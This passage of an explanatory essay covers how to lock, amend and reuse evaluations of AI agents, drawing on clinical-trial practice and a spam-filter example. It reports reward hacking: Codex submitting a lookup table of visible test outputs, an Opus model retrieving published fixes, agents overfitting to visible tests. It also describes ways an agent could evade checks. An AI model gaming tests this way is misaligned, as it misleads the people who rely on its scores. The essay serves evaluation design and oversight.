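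A setting's name does not show whether changing it is safe. Waks and Glocker give the example of batch size, the number of training examples a model processes before each adjustment. Engineers often change it to fit the available memory, but it can also affect how well the model learns. The contract therefore has to state whether the agent may change it in a given study.

The agent can read the contract and propose revisions, but only a person can approve them, and the system must first check that person's identity through a separate channel. Agreement in a chat does not count, so an agent cannot treat a busy manager's "sounds good" as permission to change the target.

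Much of the design is still only a specification:

| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Cancelling an approval if the approved plan changes | Built for certain routes |
| Accounting for every expected run, including retries | Built, tried on a study with four expected runs |
| Deciding which runs may start and when to retry | Built as an option, tried in one recorded test |
| Blocking the release of a claim that the study does not support | Prototype, not part of ordinary use |
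| General adaptation, including rules for stopping early | Specified only |
| Carrying an approved revision through to the running study | Specified only |
| Granting exceptions under stated conditions | Specified only |

The software can therefore detect some unapproved changes, but it cannot yet carry out an approved amendment from start to finish. In a check of 14 unauthorised actions, it rejected 11, but the check never reached the other three, so Waks and Glocker do not count the check as a pass. They also have not tested whether contracts lead agents to do better research. An agent that has to satisfy a contract could propose an easy study that is sure to comply.

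### How engineers repaired a faulty benchmark

In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues published a corrected version of the benchmark that OpenAI had stopped recommending (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*). They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. This is a far larger share than the 30% OpenAI had estimated, partly because they counted every change to a task's own files. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the main change was to the grading software or the computer environment, and many of these changes only narrowed the set of tests to run.

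In the last main round of checks, AI models and a human reviewer identified 200 suspect tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours judging every reported fault. They rejected the reports on 45 tasks and left those tasks unchanged, so an agent's complaint about a test was not enough to change it.

The instructions had to state every behaviour the hidden tests required, without giving away how to program it. The engineers could add a missing requirement to the instructions, but they did not weaken tests to fit the instructions or rewrite correct instructions to fit a wrong test. They discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. The only change they made to a test was to add one check.

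For example, one task asked for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If the program could not read an application's name, the hidden test required it to report "Sample" for a file called `Sample.app`. The instructions did not mention removing the `.app` extension, and no agent in the earlier trials had passed. After the engineers added this requirement to the instructions, all five systems tested solved the task.

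A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Passing showed that the instructions were now sufficient, and the engineer who tried them had no attachment to the repair.

The search for faults depended partly on agents' results. One check, of runs that leading agents had failed, contributed 39 of the 200 suspect tasks. Repairing only the tasks found this way would tend to raise those agents' scores. The other check compared instructions with tests without running any agent, so it could also find tasks that were too easy. The researchers discarded 33 tasks because their tests were too weak.

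### Leaving a record of changes

Some research teams now keep detailed records of changes to their own experiments. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether cutting off network access during grading would make correct programs fail. Before collecting the main data, they sealed their protocol, code, sample, analysis script and predictions in a dated version of the project. The software that ran the experiment would not start if any sealed file had changed.

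The researchers made five amendments, and dated and saved each one before collecting the data it affected. Four later notes corrected the reporting and added a descriptive estimate without changing any run, rule or main result. An AI model from a different developer audited the work. It could declare a result inconclusive but not a success, so an overly lenient auditor could not turn a failure into a pass.

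In an extension of the study, the known correct solution to one task failed one of its three control runs. The plan said that such a failure would make the extension inconclusive, and the researchers treated it as inconclusive. They could easily have justified dropping the task or repeating the run, but either would have meant making an exception after seeing the result.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, published a more detailed record. The experiment trained simpler programs that learn from rewards, not language-model agents, but the same method would work for either. A table lists 18 amendments with the time of each, the time it first became public, and whether it changed anything scientific. Sixteen are marked as changing nothing scientific, including repairs to the computing setup and higher spending limits.

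The other two entries add to the analysis. One lists extra descriptive measures and became public an hour before the final stage began. The second is an exploratory plan, and Metoyer states that it came after the results of the previous stage were known, so readers can treat it as a source of ideas about those results but not as a prediction of them.

Some entries are more trustworthy than others. An author could misjudge or misstate whether a change is scientific, and could put a false creation time in a file. The publication time is harder to fake because it comes from the public site where the files appeared. In one case, an amendment became public 38 minutes after the time recorded inside it. If results had arrived during those minutes, readers would have needed the publication time to see that the amendment might have been a response to them.

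### A procedure for agents

The same safeguards can be combined for an agent's test. The purpose of an amendment must be to correct the measurement. *Structure Before Intelligence* (Acharya, Al Amin and Qin, 2026) describes a system for checking scientific results in which no model may change the target or the permitted error to make a result pass, and this rule would suit an agent's test too.

1. **The agent reports the fault and leaves the test alone.** If the fault makes the task impossible or contradictory, the agent pauses. Otherwise it continues with the old version, which remains in force until somebody replaces it. Little work is lost, because the company can rescore the results later.

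2. **Someone who has not seen the effect on the score decides.** This is Evans's main requirement. In Salas (2026), *Change-Provenant Supervision*, an experiment on updating training data when an organisation's policies change, the author of the amendments could see the policies but not the cases they would affect. Nobody could discard an amendment after seeing its effects either. Without that second rule, a team could try ten reasonable corrections and keep the three that raised the score.

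3. **The reviewer checks the whole test.** A list of suspected faults may be incomplete. In Salas's experiment, six amendments made 40 items out of date, and a complete map of which items depended on which policies found them all. When one link per amendment was missing from the map, it found only 34. A separate check of every item caught the problem in all six cases.

4. **The company saves a new version and keeps the old one.** The record gives the date, the reason, the person who approved the change and the hash of each file. It also states whether anyone involved already knew the results, as Metoyer did for the exploratory plan.

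5. **The test harness scores both the baseline and the new candidate under both versions.** This separates the effect of the agent's work from the effect of the correction. Acharya and colleagues did something similar after they changed how their system weighed different errors. They had already seen some development results, so they also ran the evaluation with the original weights.

6. **The report gives both sets of scores.** Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the amendment, as they could in ACTT-1.

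The fifth step should include some cases whose correct result is known, since a repair can introduce a new fault. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes one that arose during repairs to software for checking safety benchmarks. The new scorer looked for each possible answer among a model's 50 likeliest next words. On one benchmark, usually neither answer was on that list, so the scorer returned the same default answer. The final numbers looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the underlying values. Dan and colleagues guarded against such faults by confirming that every reference solution passed the repaired tests and that an empty solution failed them.

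For the record itself, Li and colleagues recommend eight items for each fault:

- an identifier and the type of fault
- when and how somebody found it
- which results it affected
- what the wrong result looked like
- whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
- the correction, with a test that would catch the fault again
- the main result before and after the correction
- whether the fault is now fixed, and if not, why

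They regard an entry as impossible to audit if it leaves out what the wrong result looked like or how far it moved.

### Correcting 40 labels in the spam filter's test

Suppose the spam-filter agent has raised accuracy from the 90.0% baseline to 91.0%. It cannot open `test.csv`, but it notices that many invoices from one supplier are labeled "spam" in `train.csv`. It suspects that the test has the same problem, reports this, and keeps working against the current version.

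The company asks an employee who has seen no scores to relabel all 1,000 test messages without seeing the filter's answers. A second employee settles the cases where the new labels differ from the old ones. They find 40 wrong labels, and the company saves the corrected file as version 2.

Correcting a wrong label removes an error if the filter had classified the message correctly, and adds one if the filter had matched the wrong label. The new filter also crashes on one of the 40 messages, which counts as an error under either the original or the corrected labels.

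| | Baseline filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under version 1 | 900 (90.0%) | 910 (91.0%) |
| Errors that become correct answers | +28 | +27 |
| Correct answers that become errors | −12 | −12 |
| Correct under version 2 | 916 (91.6%) | 925 (92.5%) |

The new filter now meets the 92% target, although nobody has changed the filter. Its advantage over the baseline has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.9 points. The 0.1-point drop is a single message and means little by itself, but it shows that the correction did not reveal any improvement. If the company compared the new filter's 92.5% with the baseline's old score of 90.0%, it would credit the agent with 2.5 points, 1.6 of which come from the corrected labels.

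Checking the whole test also matters. If the employees had looked only at the new filter's 90 errors, they would have found the 27 wrong labels that counted against it and missed the 12 that counted in its favour. Its score would have been too high, at 937 out of 1,000, even though every correction was right.

The company must still decide what the 92% target means under the new labels. If it wanted at least 92% of messages handled correctly, the new filter succeeds, and version 2 is the better evidence for this. But if it chose 92% to require a two-point improvement, the equivalent target is now 93.6%, and the filter misses it. The person who approves the amendment should settle this before anyone rescores the filters, because afterwards everyone will be able to see which reading lets the agent pass.

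In a small company, everybody may already know the scores. Evans describes an alternative for large, long trials. Researchers use the first part of the data to choose an outcome, then test it only on data collected later. The company could use the old messages to decide how to change its labels and target, then collect 1,000 new messages and judge both filters on those.

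## Can a locked test be worn out by repeated use?

A test can mislead even if nobody edits it or copies its answers. Every time an agent tries a new version and sees the score, it has another chance of a lucky result. Karpathy's agent could make about 100 attempts in a night.

### The best of a hundred tries

Suppose the spam filter's true accuracy, meaning its long-run accuracy on all the company's mail, is 90%. Its score on 1,000 test messages will still vary, because some samples happen to contain more easy messages than others. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

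√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 percentage points. A score of 92% is about two standard errors above the truth, and the filter has roughly a 2% chance of reaching it by luck.

If the agent tries 100 versions that are no better than the original, and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 92% is a little over 80%. The same arithmetic applies to a trial that measures many outcomes and reports the best.

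Real versions of a filter share most of their code and face the same test messages, so their scores are not independent and tend to be too high or too low together. If any two versions shared about 55 of their 100 errors, the chance that at least one of the 100 versions would reach 92% would be about one in three. If they shared 91, the chance would be about 9%.

However, an agent usually builds each version on the best one so far, so small lucky gains can add up. Suppose each change alters the filter's answers on four borderline messages, different ones each time, and each new answer is as likely to be a correction as a mistake. On average, these changes don't affect the filter's accuracy. But if the agent keeps only those that raise the score, it gains an average of three-quarters of a correct answer on the test per attempt. After about 27 attempts, the score will have risen from 90% to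 92%, while the true accuracy is still 90%.

The agent in this example learned a little about the labels from each score, even though it has not opened `test.csv` or edited anything and may believe that every change it kept was an improvement.

### Repeated looks at a clinical trial

A trial's data monitoring committee faces a similar problem, because it examines the results several times as they build up. If a trial stopped and declared success the first time the difference between the groups was significant at the 5% level, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of a false success over five evenly spaced looks. This is less than the 23% for five independent outcomes, because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones.

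In a group-sequential design, researchers fix the looks and a stricter threshold for each before the trial starts. The table gives two standard sets of thresholds for five looks. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed the first, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed the second. Both keep the total risk of a false success at 5%.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
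| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop a trial early, but they make the final test much stricter than in a trial with no early looks. With O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds, only an overwhelming difference can stop the trial at the first look, but the final test is only slightly stricter.

Both sets require the researchers to know in advance how many looks there will be and when. But real trials recruit patients unevenly, and a committee may need an extra meeting. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a more flexible method, now called alpha spending. Alpha is the total risk of a false success that the researchers accept. Before the trial, they choose a function α(*t*) that sets how much of this risk they may have used once a fraction *t* of the planned data is in. The function starts at zero and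 reaches the full 5% at the end.

With the function α(*t*) = 0.05*t*, a first look at 40% of the data may use 2 percentage points of risk. If the second look comes at 70%, it may use another 1.5 points. The statistician sets the second threshold so that a useless drug has a 1.5% chance of failing the first look and then passing the second. The last 1.5 points remain for the final analysis. The committee can move or add a look without exceeding 5% total risk, as long as the results so far don't influence the timing.

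### Changes planned in advance

Researchers can also plan changes to the trial itself. For example, a trial might start with two doses of a drug and drop the less promising one halfway through. The remaining dose may have been ahead partly by luck, so the final analysis has to allow for how the researchers chose it.

Trials with planned changes of this kind are called adaptive designs. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) covers them in a draft guideline, E20 *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation, the draft does not cover unplanned changes, such as amendments that a monitoring committee proposes during the trial. It would therefore not cover the new primary outcome in CAPRICORN.

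The council released the draft for consultation in June 2025. The American version, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labeled "Not for implementation". E20 was still a draft after the council's June 2026 meeting. The final guideline reported in Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* was an annex to E6(R3). Drug companies have broadly welcomed E20, but Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* their objection that it seems to demand more justification for an adaptive design than for an ordinary one.

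The company cannot simply reuse thresholds from trials in an agent's test, because a trial normally collects new data on an unchanged treatment, while the spam-filter job tests a changing filter on the same data. But the company can still decide before the first attempt how much total risk of a false success it will accept.

### Fresh test cases for every update

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, applies this idea to agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools or workflows. The agent may search for improvements however it likes on development data. Before a change becomes permanent, it has to go through a fixed procedure:

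1. The surrounding software freezes the candidate, so that the agent can no longer adjust it.
2. The software draws fresh test cases that played no part in developing the candidate, and runs both the candidate and the current version on them.
3. The candidate must beat the current version on at least one main measure by a margin set in advance, after an allowance for chance.
4. On every protected ability, it must not fall more than a set amount below a fixed reference version, again after an allowance for chance.
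5. It must pass all mandatory checks, such as limits on its permissions. A high score cannot make up for failing one.
6. It handles a limited share of real work before the software adopts it fully.

For the spam filter, the main measure would be accuracy, and letting customers' invoices through could be a protected ability. If the agent sees the test result and revises the candidate, the revised version needs new test cases. When the evidence is inconclusive, the current version stays in place, and the result is logged as inconclusive, not as a failure.

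The third and fourth steps require an estimate of how far luck could have distorted the comparison. For each message, let *D* be +1 if only the new filter classifies it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of *D* over *n* messages is the measured improvement. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent values, each within a range of width *w*, exceeds its true mean by *t* or more:

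chance ≤ exp(−2*nt*² / *w*²)

Here *D* runs from −1 to +1, so *w* is 2 and the limit becomes exp(−*nt*²/2). Setting this equal to an accepted error *a* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 ln(1/*a*) / *t*²

For a 5% risk of error and a *t* of 2 percentage points, *n* is 2 × 3.00 / 0.0004, or about 15,000 messages. The company can then subtract 2 points from the measured improvement, with at most a 5% risk that the result is still too high.

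This does not guarantee that a good candidate will pass. Suppose the required margin is 2 points and the new filter is truly 4 points better. By bad luck it might measure only 2 points better, and subtracting the 2-point allowance would leave 0, so it would fail. To give such a filter at least a 95% chance of passing, the company would have to halve *t*, which quadruples the number of messages to about 60,000.

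These numbers are so large partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two filters disagree on every message. Two versions of a spam filter usually agree on most messages. If they disagreed on 10% of them, the usual normal approximation would give about 700 messages for the same 2-point allowance. Lonkar acknowledges that methods that account for the actual variation can need fewer cases.

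The messages also have to be independent. Fifty copies of the same fraudulent invoice give much less evidence than 50 unrelated messages, so the company should sample whole spam campaigns instead of treating each copy as a separate case.

### A risk budget for endless updates

Testing each candidate on fresh cases prevents the agent from building up lucky gains on one set of messages, but a useless candidate can still pass by chance if the agent makes enough attempts. If 100 useless candidates each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would almost certainly pass.

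Lonkar therefore gives each successive candidate a smaller share of the total risk, in proportion to 1/*j*² for candidate number *j*. The count never restarts, even after a rejection. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total risk stays within the budget however many candidates the agent proposes. With one measure and a total risk of 5%, the first candidate could have a 3% risk of wrongly passing, the tenth 0.03%, and the hundredth 0.0003%.

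The scorer may also be too generous, especially if it is a language model. A new version might write more persuasively without doing better work. Lonkar's method therefore takes a second fresh sample and evaluates it with both the usual scorer and a more trustworthy procedure, such as human reviewers who don't know which version produced which answer. It then subtracts a cautious estimate of the usual scorer's bias in favour of the new version. A filter scored against carefully checked labels would not need this step.

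The bias check requires many cases. In Lonkar's planning example, a candidate must pass three tests, and its true results exceed the required levels by 10 points. The first candidate needs about 85,000 cases per test, four-fifths of them for the bias check, and the hundredth needs about 232,000. This increase is modest compared with the drop in accepted risk, because the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of 1/*a*. Still, few companies could afford even 85,000 cases per test if people had to review most of them.

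### Replacing the reference version

The fixed reference prevents a slow decline. Suppose each update could block one percentage point more of customers' invoices than the version before it. Each change would look minor, but after 20 updates the filter could be blocking 20 points more. If every update has to stay within one point of the same reference, the total loss cannot exceed one point.

A reference eventually becomes outdated, and replacing it would normally let the decline start again. Lonkar therefore requires a separate bridge test, which compares the proposed reference with the old one on fresh cases. The new reference may be worse by no more than an amount fixed in advance, and the test uses part of the same risk budget.

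If updates may fall *ε* below the current reference, and the successive replacements may lose *ρ*₁, *ρ*₂ and so on up to *ρ*ₖ, the total decline from the original reference is at most

*ε* + *ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … + *ρ*ₖ

With a tolerance of one point for updates and half a point for each of three replacements, the filter can be at most 2.5 points worse than the original on that ability, apart from the small overall risk of error.

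The bound applies only while the measure and the kind of mail stay the same. If spammers change their methods between the second and third reference, a half-point loss on the old mail and a half-point loss on the new mail do not add up to a one-point loss on either. The bound also does not cover abilities that nobody listed as protected.

### Tested only in simulation

Lonkar tested the method on randomly generated scores, not on a real agent. Each simulated campaign had ten candidates. Each candidate had an even chance of being 25 points better than the current version or 10 points worse, and the scorer overrated candidates by 0, 10 or 25 points. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination of scorer and sample size.

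The full method never accepted a harmful candidate in these runs. At least one harmful candidate passed in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns when the bias check was removed and the scorer scored candidates 25 points too high. With smaller biases, the method without the check accepted no harmful candidates either, so in this simulation the check mattered only when the scorer was badly wrong.

The protection also blocked some useful updates. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the full method accepted only 53–76% of the good candidates, although every one was a 25-point improvement. With 20,000 cases, it accepted all of them. Real updates usually bring much smaller improvements, which take far more cases to detect.

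Lonkar also tested the method with an unrepresentative sample for the bias check. The scorer overrated candidates by 25 points in the main test but by only 5 in the sample meant to measure its bias. The method then accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign. An agent could get past the method in the same way if the scorer happened to overrate its changes mainly on the test cases.

### Counting every attempt

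CONFIRM, Wei and colleagues' system for freezing an agent's plan for analysing brain scans, handles repeated attempts more simply. It divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests tried, using the largest of three counts: the number declared in the plan, the number in the agent's logged history, and the number of measurements the software actually analysed.

When a plan fails and the agent proposes revisions, the count includes the original tests and every distinct revision tried so far. A revision that passes has to pass again using the final count. Suppose the original plan had one test and the first revision is significant at 2%. The count is two, so the threshold is 2.5% and the revision passes for now. If the agent then tries three more revisions, the count rises to five and the threshold falls to 1%, so the first revision no longer passes.

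Even then, CONFIRM treats the result as exploratory, because the agent proposed its revisions after learning why the original plan had failed on the same data. Dividing a threshold by the number of tests does not fully correct for that. The system therefore keeps further data out of the search and uses them only after the revised plan and the final number of tests are fixed.

The spam filter shows why this last step matters. To keep the total risk of a lucky pass at 5% across 100 versions, each version can be allowed only a 0.05% chance of passing by luck, which raises the required score from 92% to 93.1%. That is enough if the agent chose all 100 versions before seeing any scores. But an agent that checks its score after each change and keeps the ones that raise it by luck would reach 93.1% after about 41 attempts.

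### What each remedy costs

The table compares the remedies in a case where a filter's true accuracy is 90% and an agent tries up to 100 versions without improving it. The percentages assume that the agent does not use earlier scores to design later versions, though those in the row for new messages would be the same if it did.

| Remedy | Chance of a false success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 80% if the scores are independent | None |
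| Allow only ten versions | About 16% if the scores are independent | The agent has less chance of finding a real improvement |
| Require 93.1% | Less than 5% | A filter with a true accuracy of 92% passes about one time in nine |
| Test only the chosen version on 1,000 new messages | About 2% | Someone has to label the messages |

For the spam filter, labelling new messages is the most practical option. At ten seconds each, a person can label 1,000 in under three hours, and the agent can use the old messages without limit. Labelling the 15,000 messages from Hoeffding's formula would take more than 40 hours, which may be worth it for a filter that handles millions of messages but not for a small company's.

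In other jobs, new cases are much harder to get. A test for a software repair can take an engineer hours to write and check, and there may not be enough new patients with a rare disease. Limiting the number of attempts or raising the threshold then makes more sense, though either can make a company miss a real improvement.

The company can also give the agent less information. The test harness might report a new score only when it beats the previous best by at least one point. A change that affects four messages can raise the score by at most 0.4 points, so the agent could no longer collect small lucky gains one at a time. But it would also miss real improvements of half a point and find it harder to tell which of its ideas were working. Lonkar cites a more refined version of this approach, the "reusable holdout" that Cynthia Dwork and others published in 2015, which controls how much each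 answer reveals about the test data. Ding and colleagues went further and never showed their agents the held-out scores.

Whichever remedy the company chooses, it has to count a failed final test as a use of the data. If the score on the new messages is 91.2% and the company tells the agent that score and has it keep working, the next version has to be tested on another set of messages.

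## What can locking not prevent, and where does the comparison with medicine fail?

Fresh messages protect the spam filter's final score from luck, and a copy of `score.py` outside the workspace protects it from edits. But the agent can still fit its work to the tests it sees or look up published answers. The measure may also have been wrong from the start, which locking doesn't fix.

### Fitting the work to the visible tests

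Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). Each task had a written specification and two sets of tests. The agents could run the visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The hidden tests combined the same features, as real use would, and required nothing that the specification had not already demanded. In the database task, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query. For each finished program, the researchers computed

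gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

A program that fully meets the specification has a gap of zero.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task, so those scores barely separated good programs from bad ones. The hidden tests did separate them, and the gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with the size of the project. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

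In one of the most extreme cases, Codex was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It submitted a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to their correct outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Nobody had edited the evaluation setup, so neither a hash nor a trusted score on the visible tests would have exposed the table.

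Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked individually but failed when used together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each kind of query separately and kept no shared record of the columns. Zhao and colleagues count all such gaps between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking. But many of the programs were genuine, incomplete attempts at a hard task, so the gap is better read as how much the visible score overstates how well a program works.

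Adding visible tests did not reliably close the gap. When the researchers added tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close it either.

An agent can also overfit even when it knows it will face hidden tests. In a second study of the recitation program, Askarbekuly and colleagues told both agents that the final programs would be scored on unseen cases and that memorised answers would not help. Claude Code had written no answers into its programs in the first study, yet in all three runs of the second its error score was 1.6 to 2 times as high on the hidden cases as on the visible ones. The hidden cases may have been somewhat harder.

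### Looking up a published answer

Benchmarks built from old bugs have another weakness, because the fixes are often still online. Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, examined this on the first version of SWE-bench Pro, which has since been corrected. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that a language model audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones. The agent usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in later versions of the code kept in the project's history.

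Cursor then removed the history before each run, restored it only for scoring, and blocked internet access except to download software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The retrieved repairs had contributed about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but closing the routes to them lowered its score by only 14. The model could evidently have repaired most of those bugs itself, much like the Dreadnode agents that solved more tasks honestly once told not to cheat. Part of the 14-point drop may instead come from faulty hidden tests that require a detail the task never mentions, since copying the known repair may be the only way to pass them.

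Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it promotes its own private benchmark as less open to this problem. But Cursor's model had the largest drop in the comparison, which makes the result harder to dismiss as advertising. Jain also notes that the size of the drop depends on the instructions, and that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to work without stopping.

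Programmers routinely look things up, and some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent does so. Whether to block the web therefore depends on what the score should measure, and the brief should settle that before the work starts.

### A lock on the wrong measure

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous human supervision. The compiler had passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, but it failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests. In almost all the failures, it accepted programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks only whether valid programs run correctly. The agent had not gamed those tests, so locking them would have made no difference.

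Medicine has a long history of this problem with surrogate outcomes. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, explain that researchers often replace what matters to patients, meaning how they feel, function or survive, with something quicker to measure, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. Trials can then be shorter and smaller. The replacement is valid only under two conditions:

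- It correlates strongly with the outcome that matters to patients.
- A treatment's effect on it fully captures the treatment's net effect on that outcome.

The second condition often fails, because a drug can help or harm a patient by a route that bypasses the surrogate.

The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and some drugs suppress them well. Doctors prescribed these drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. CAST compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The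 investigators stopped both drugs early.

If CAST's primary outcome had instead been the number of extra beats, the drugs would have looked like a success even if registration, blinding and a locked protocol had all worked perfectly.

The trial does not show that every surrogate is misleading, or even that these drugs harm every heart patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors later applied the result to patients very different from those in the trial. DeMets and colleagues accept blood pressure as a valid surrogate for drugs that lower it, but add that a surrogate validated for one class of drug may fail for another.

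The same caution applies to the spam filter's accuracy. Among filters that make the usual mix of mistakes, the more accurate one probably serves customers better. This can stop being true when the agent makes the filter stricter, as in the earlier example where it reached 92.5% accuracy by blocking customers' invoices. The company could catch this the way CAST did, by occasionally measuring the outcome it cares about, such as how many invoices customers report missing.

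### Where an agent is harder to restrain than a researcher

A wrong measure can mislead a company and a hospital alike. In other respects, the safeguards of medicine fit agents poorly.

The comparison with medicine fails most clearly on blinding. Trial staff can do their work without knowing which group is ahead, but an agent usually needs a score after each attempt to know what to change next. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a partial substitute for blinding, designed for research agents that train models. The agents see their score on one set of data but never its correct answers, and they never report their own results. The system chooses the final version using scores on a second set, which are hidden from both the agents and the search procedure. This keeps the final choice blind, but lucky gains and overfitting can still affect the search before it.

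The records also differ in who writes them. In Study 329, staff at 12 sites rated patients and filled in forms, so falsifying the data as a whole would have taken many people. The agent in the spam-filter job may be the only one writing `results.log`, unless the test harness keeps it. But the 2001 article on Study 329 showed that data recorded by many people can still be reported dishonestly.

The pace of change is another difference from medicine. *Analysis of integrated clinical trial protocols in early phases* found an average of 1.4 substantial amendments per application across 2,969 applications for early trials. *Common Clinical Trial Amendments* defines an amendment as substantial if it is likely to significantly affect patients' safety or the trial's scientific value. The UK's 64 ethics committees reviewed 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22, or about two a week per committee,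 according to *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*. The same review cites American estimates from 2016 that implementing one amendment cost between $141,000 and $535,000 on average, which gives researchers a strong reason not to propose changes lightly.

An agent has no such reason. It could easily report 200 suspected faults in a day. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro needed about two hours for each suspect task. At that rate, checking one day's reports would take 50 people a full working day. A single reviewer would have less than two and a half minutes for each report and would probably start approving whatever sounded plausible. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that agents that modify themselves could change far faster than people can audit them. A company could limit how many amendments an agent may propose,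 or review them in weekly batches.

Finally, researchers have something to lose. Journals can reject their articles, regulators can refuse to approve a drug, and a false statement can end a career. This accountability is patchy in practice, as the journals' handling of the COMPare letters and of Study 329 showed. But an agent has no career or licence to lose, so its signed promise not to change the test has little force. Customers and regulators can instead hold accountable the people who deploy the agent and report its results.

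### What cheap repetition changes

In one respect, agents are much easier to check than medical trials. Nobody can return patients to their condition before treatment and run the trial again, but evaluators can usually rerun the original test on an agent's work in minutes, and even repeating the whole job may be cheap. The 2,046 runs in the SpecBench study cost $38,904 in model fees, or about $19 each.

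Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that registering a plan in advance matters more when experiments are fast and cheap. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, which limits how many versions of a study a researcher can try. Without that limit, a researcher can try hundreds and publish the one that worked. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argue instead that registering a plan has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

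To illustrate the danger, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let a number mentioned beforehand pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three background instructions, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of mentioning it, five questions and two rules for extreme answers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment, all of them defensible. In some versions the model showed a stronger effect than people usually do, in some it showed none, and in some it showed the reverse. Publishing the code for one version would let others reproduce its result but would not reveal the other 2,429 versions.

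Vaccaro sees direct counterparts in AI agent experiments to three familiar problems in research on people. Researchers can stop collecting answers when the results look good, score the answers in several ways and keep the best measure, or report only the models and instructions that confirmed their hypothesis. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register the exact model, instructions and analysis in advance, and disclose how many versions they tried while preparing the study.

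These proposals concern choices made by human researchers and do not address agents that edit their own tests. The agents in Vaccaro's experiments are the subjects, like patients in a trial, whereas the spam-filter agent is in the researcher's position. Disclosing every attempt is useful in both cases, because trying more versions makes a good score by chance more likely, but registration does not stop an agent from editing `score.py`.

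### Should the evaluation develop with the agent?

The differences so far mostly favour stricter locks. The best argument for looser ones is that a fixed evaluation can limit how much an agent improves. Once an agent passes every test, the scores no longer show which changes are improvements. Some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no automatic test, so an AI judge has to score it, and the judge may need improving as much as the writer. Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluation fixed in their system for stability and safety. They note that this prevents the system from modifying itself fully, and suggest letting future agents adapt the evaluation.

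People also discover what they want by looking at results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers quickly revised their criteria as they examined a language model's outputs. Criteria written entirely in advance would have missed what those developers learned.

Some experimental evidence supports evaluations that change. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The practice problems became harder as the agents improved in one run and stayed the same in a second. On 244 held-out problems, the best agent from the first run solved 45.1% and the best from the second solved 32.0%.

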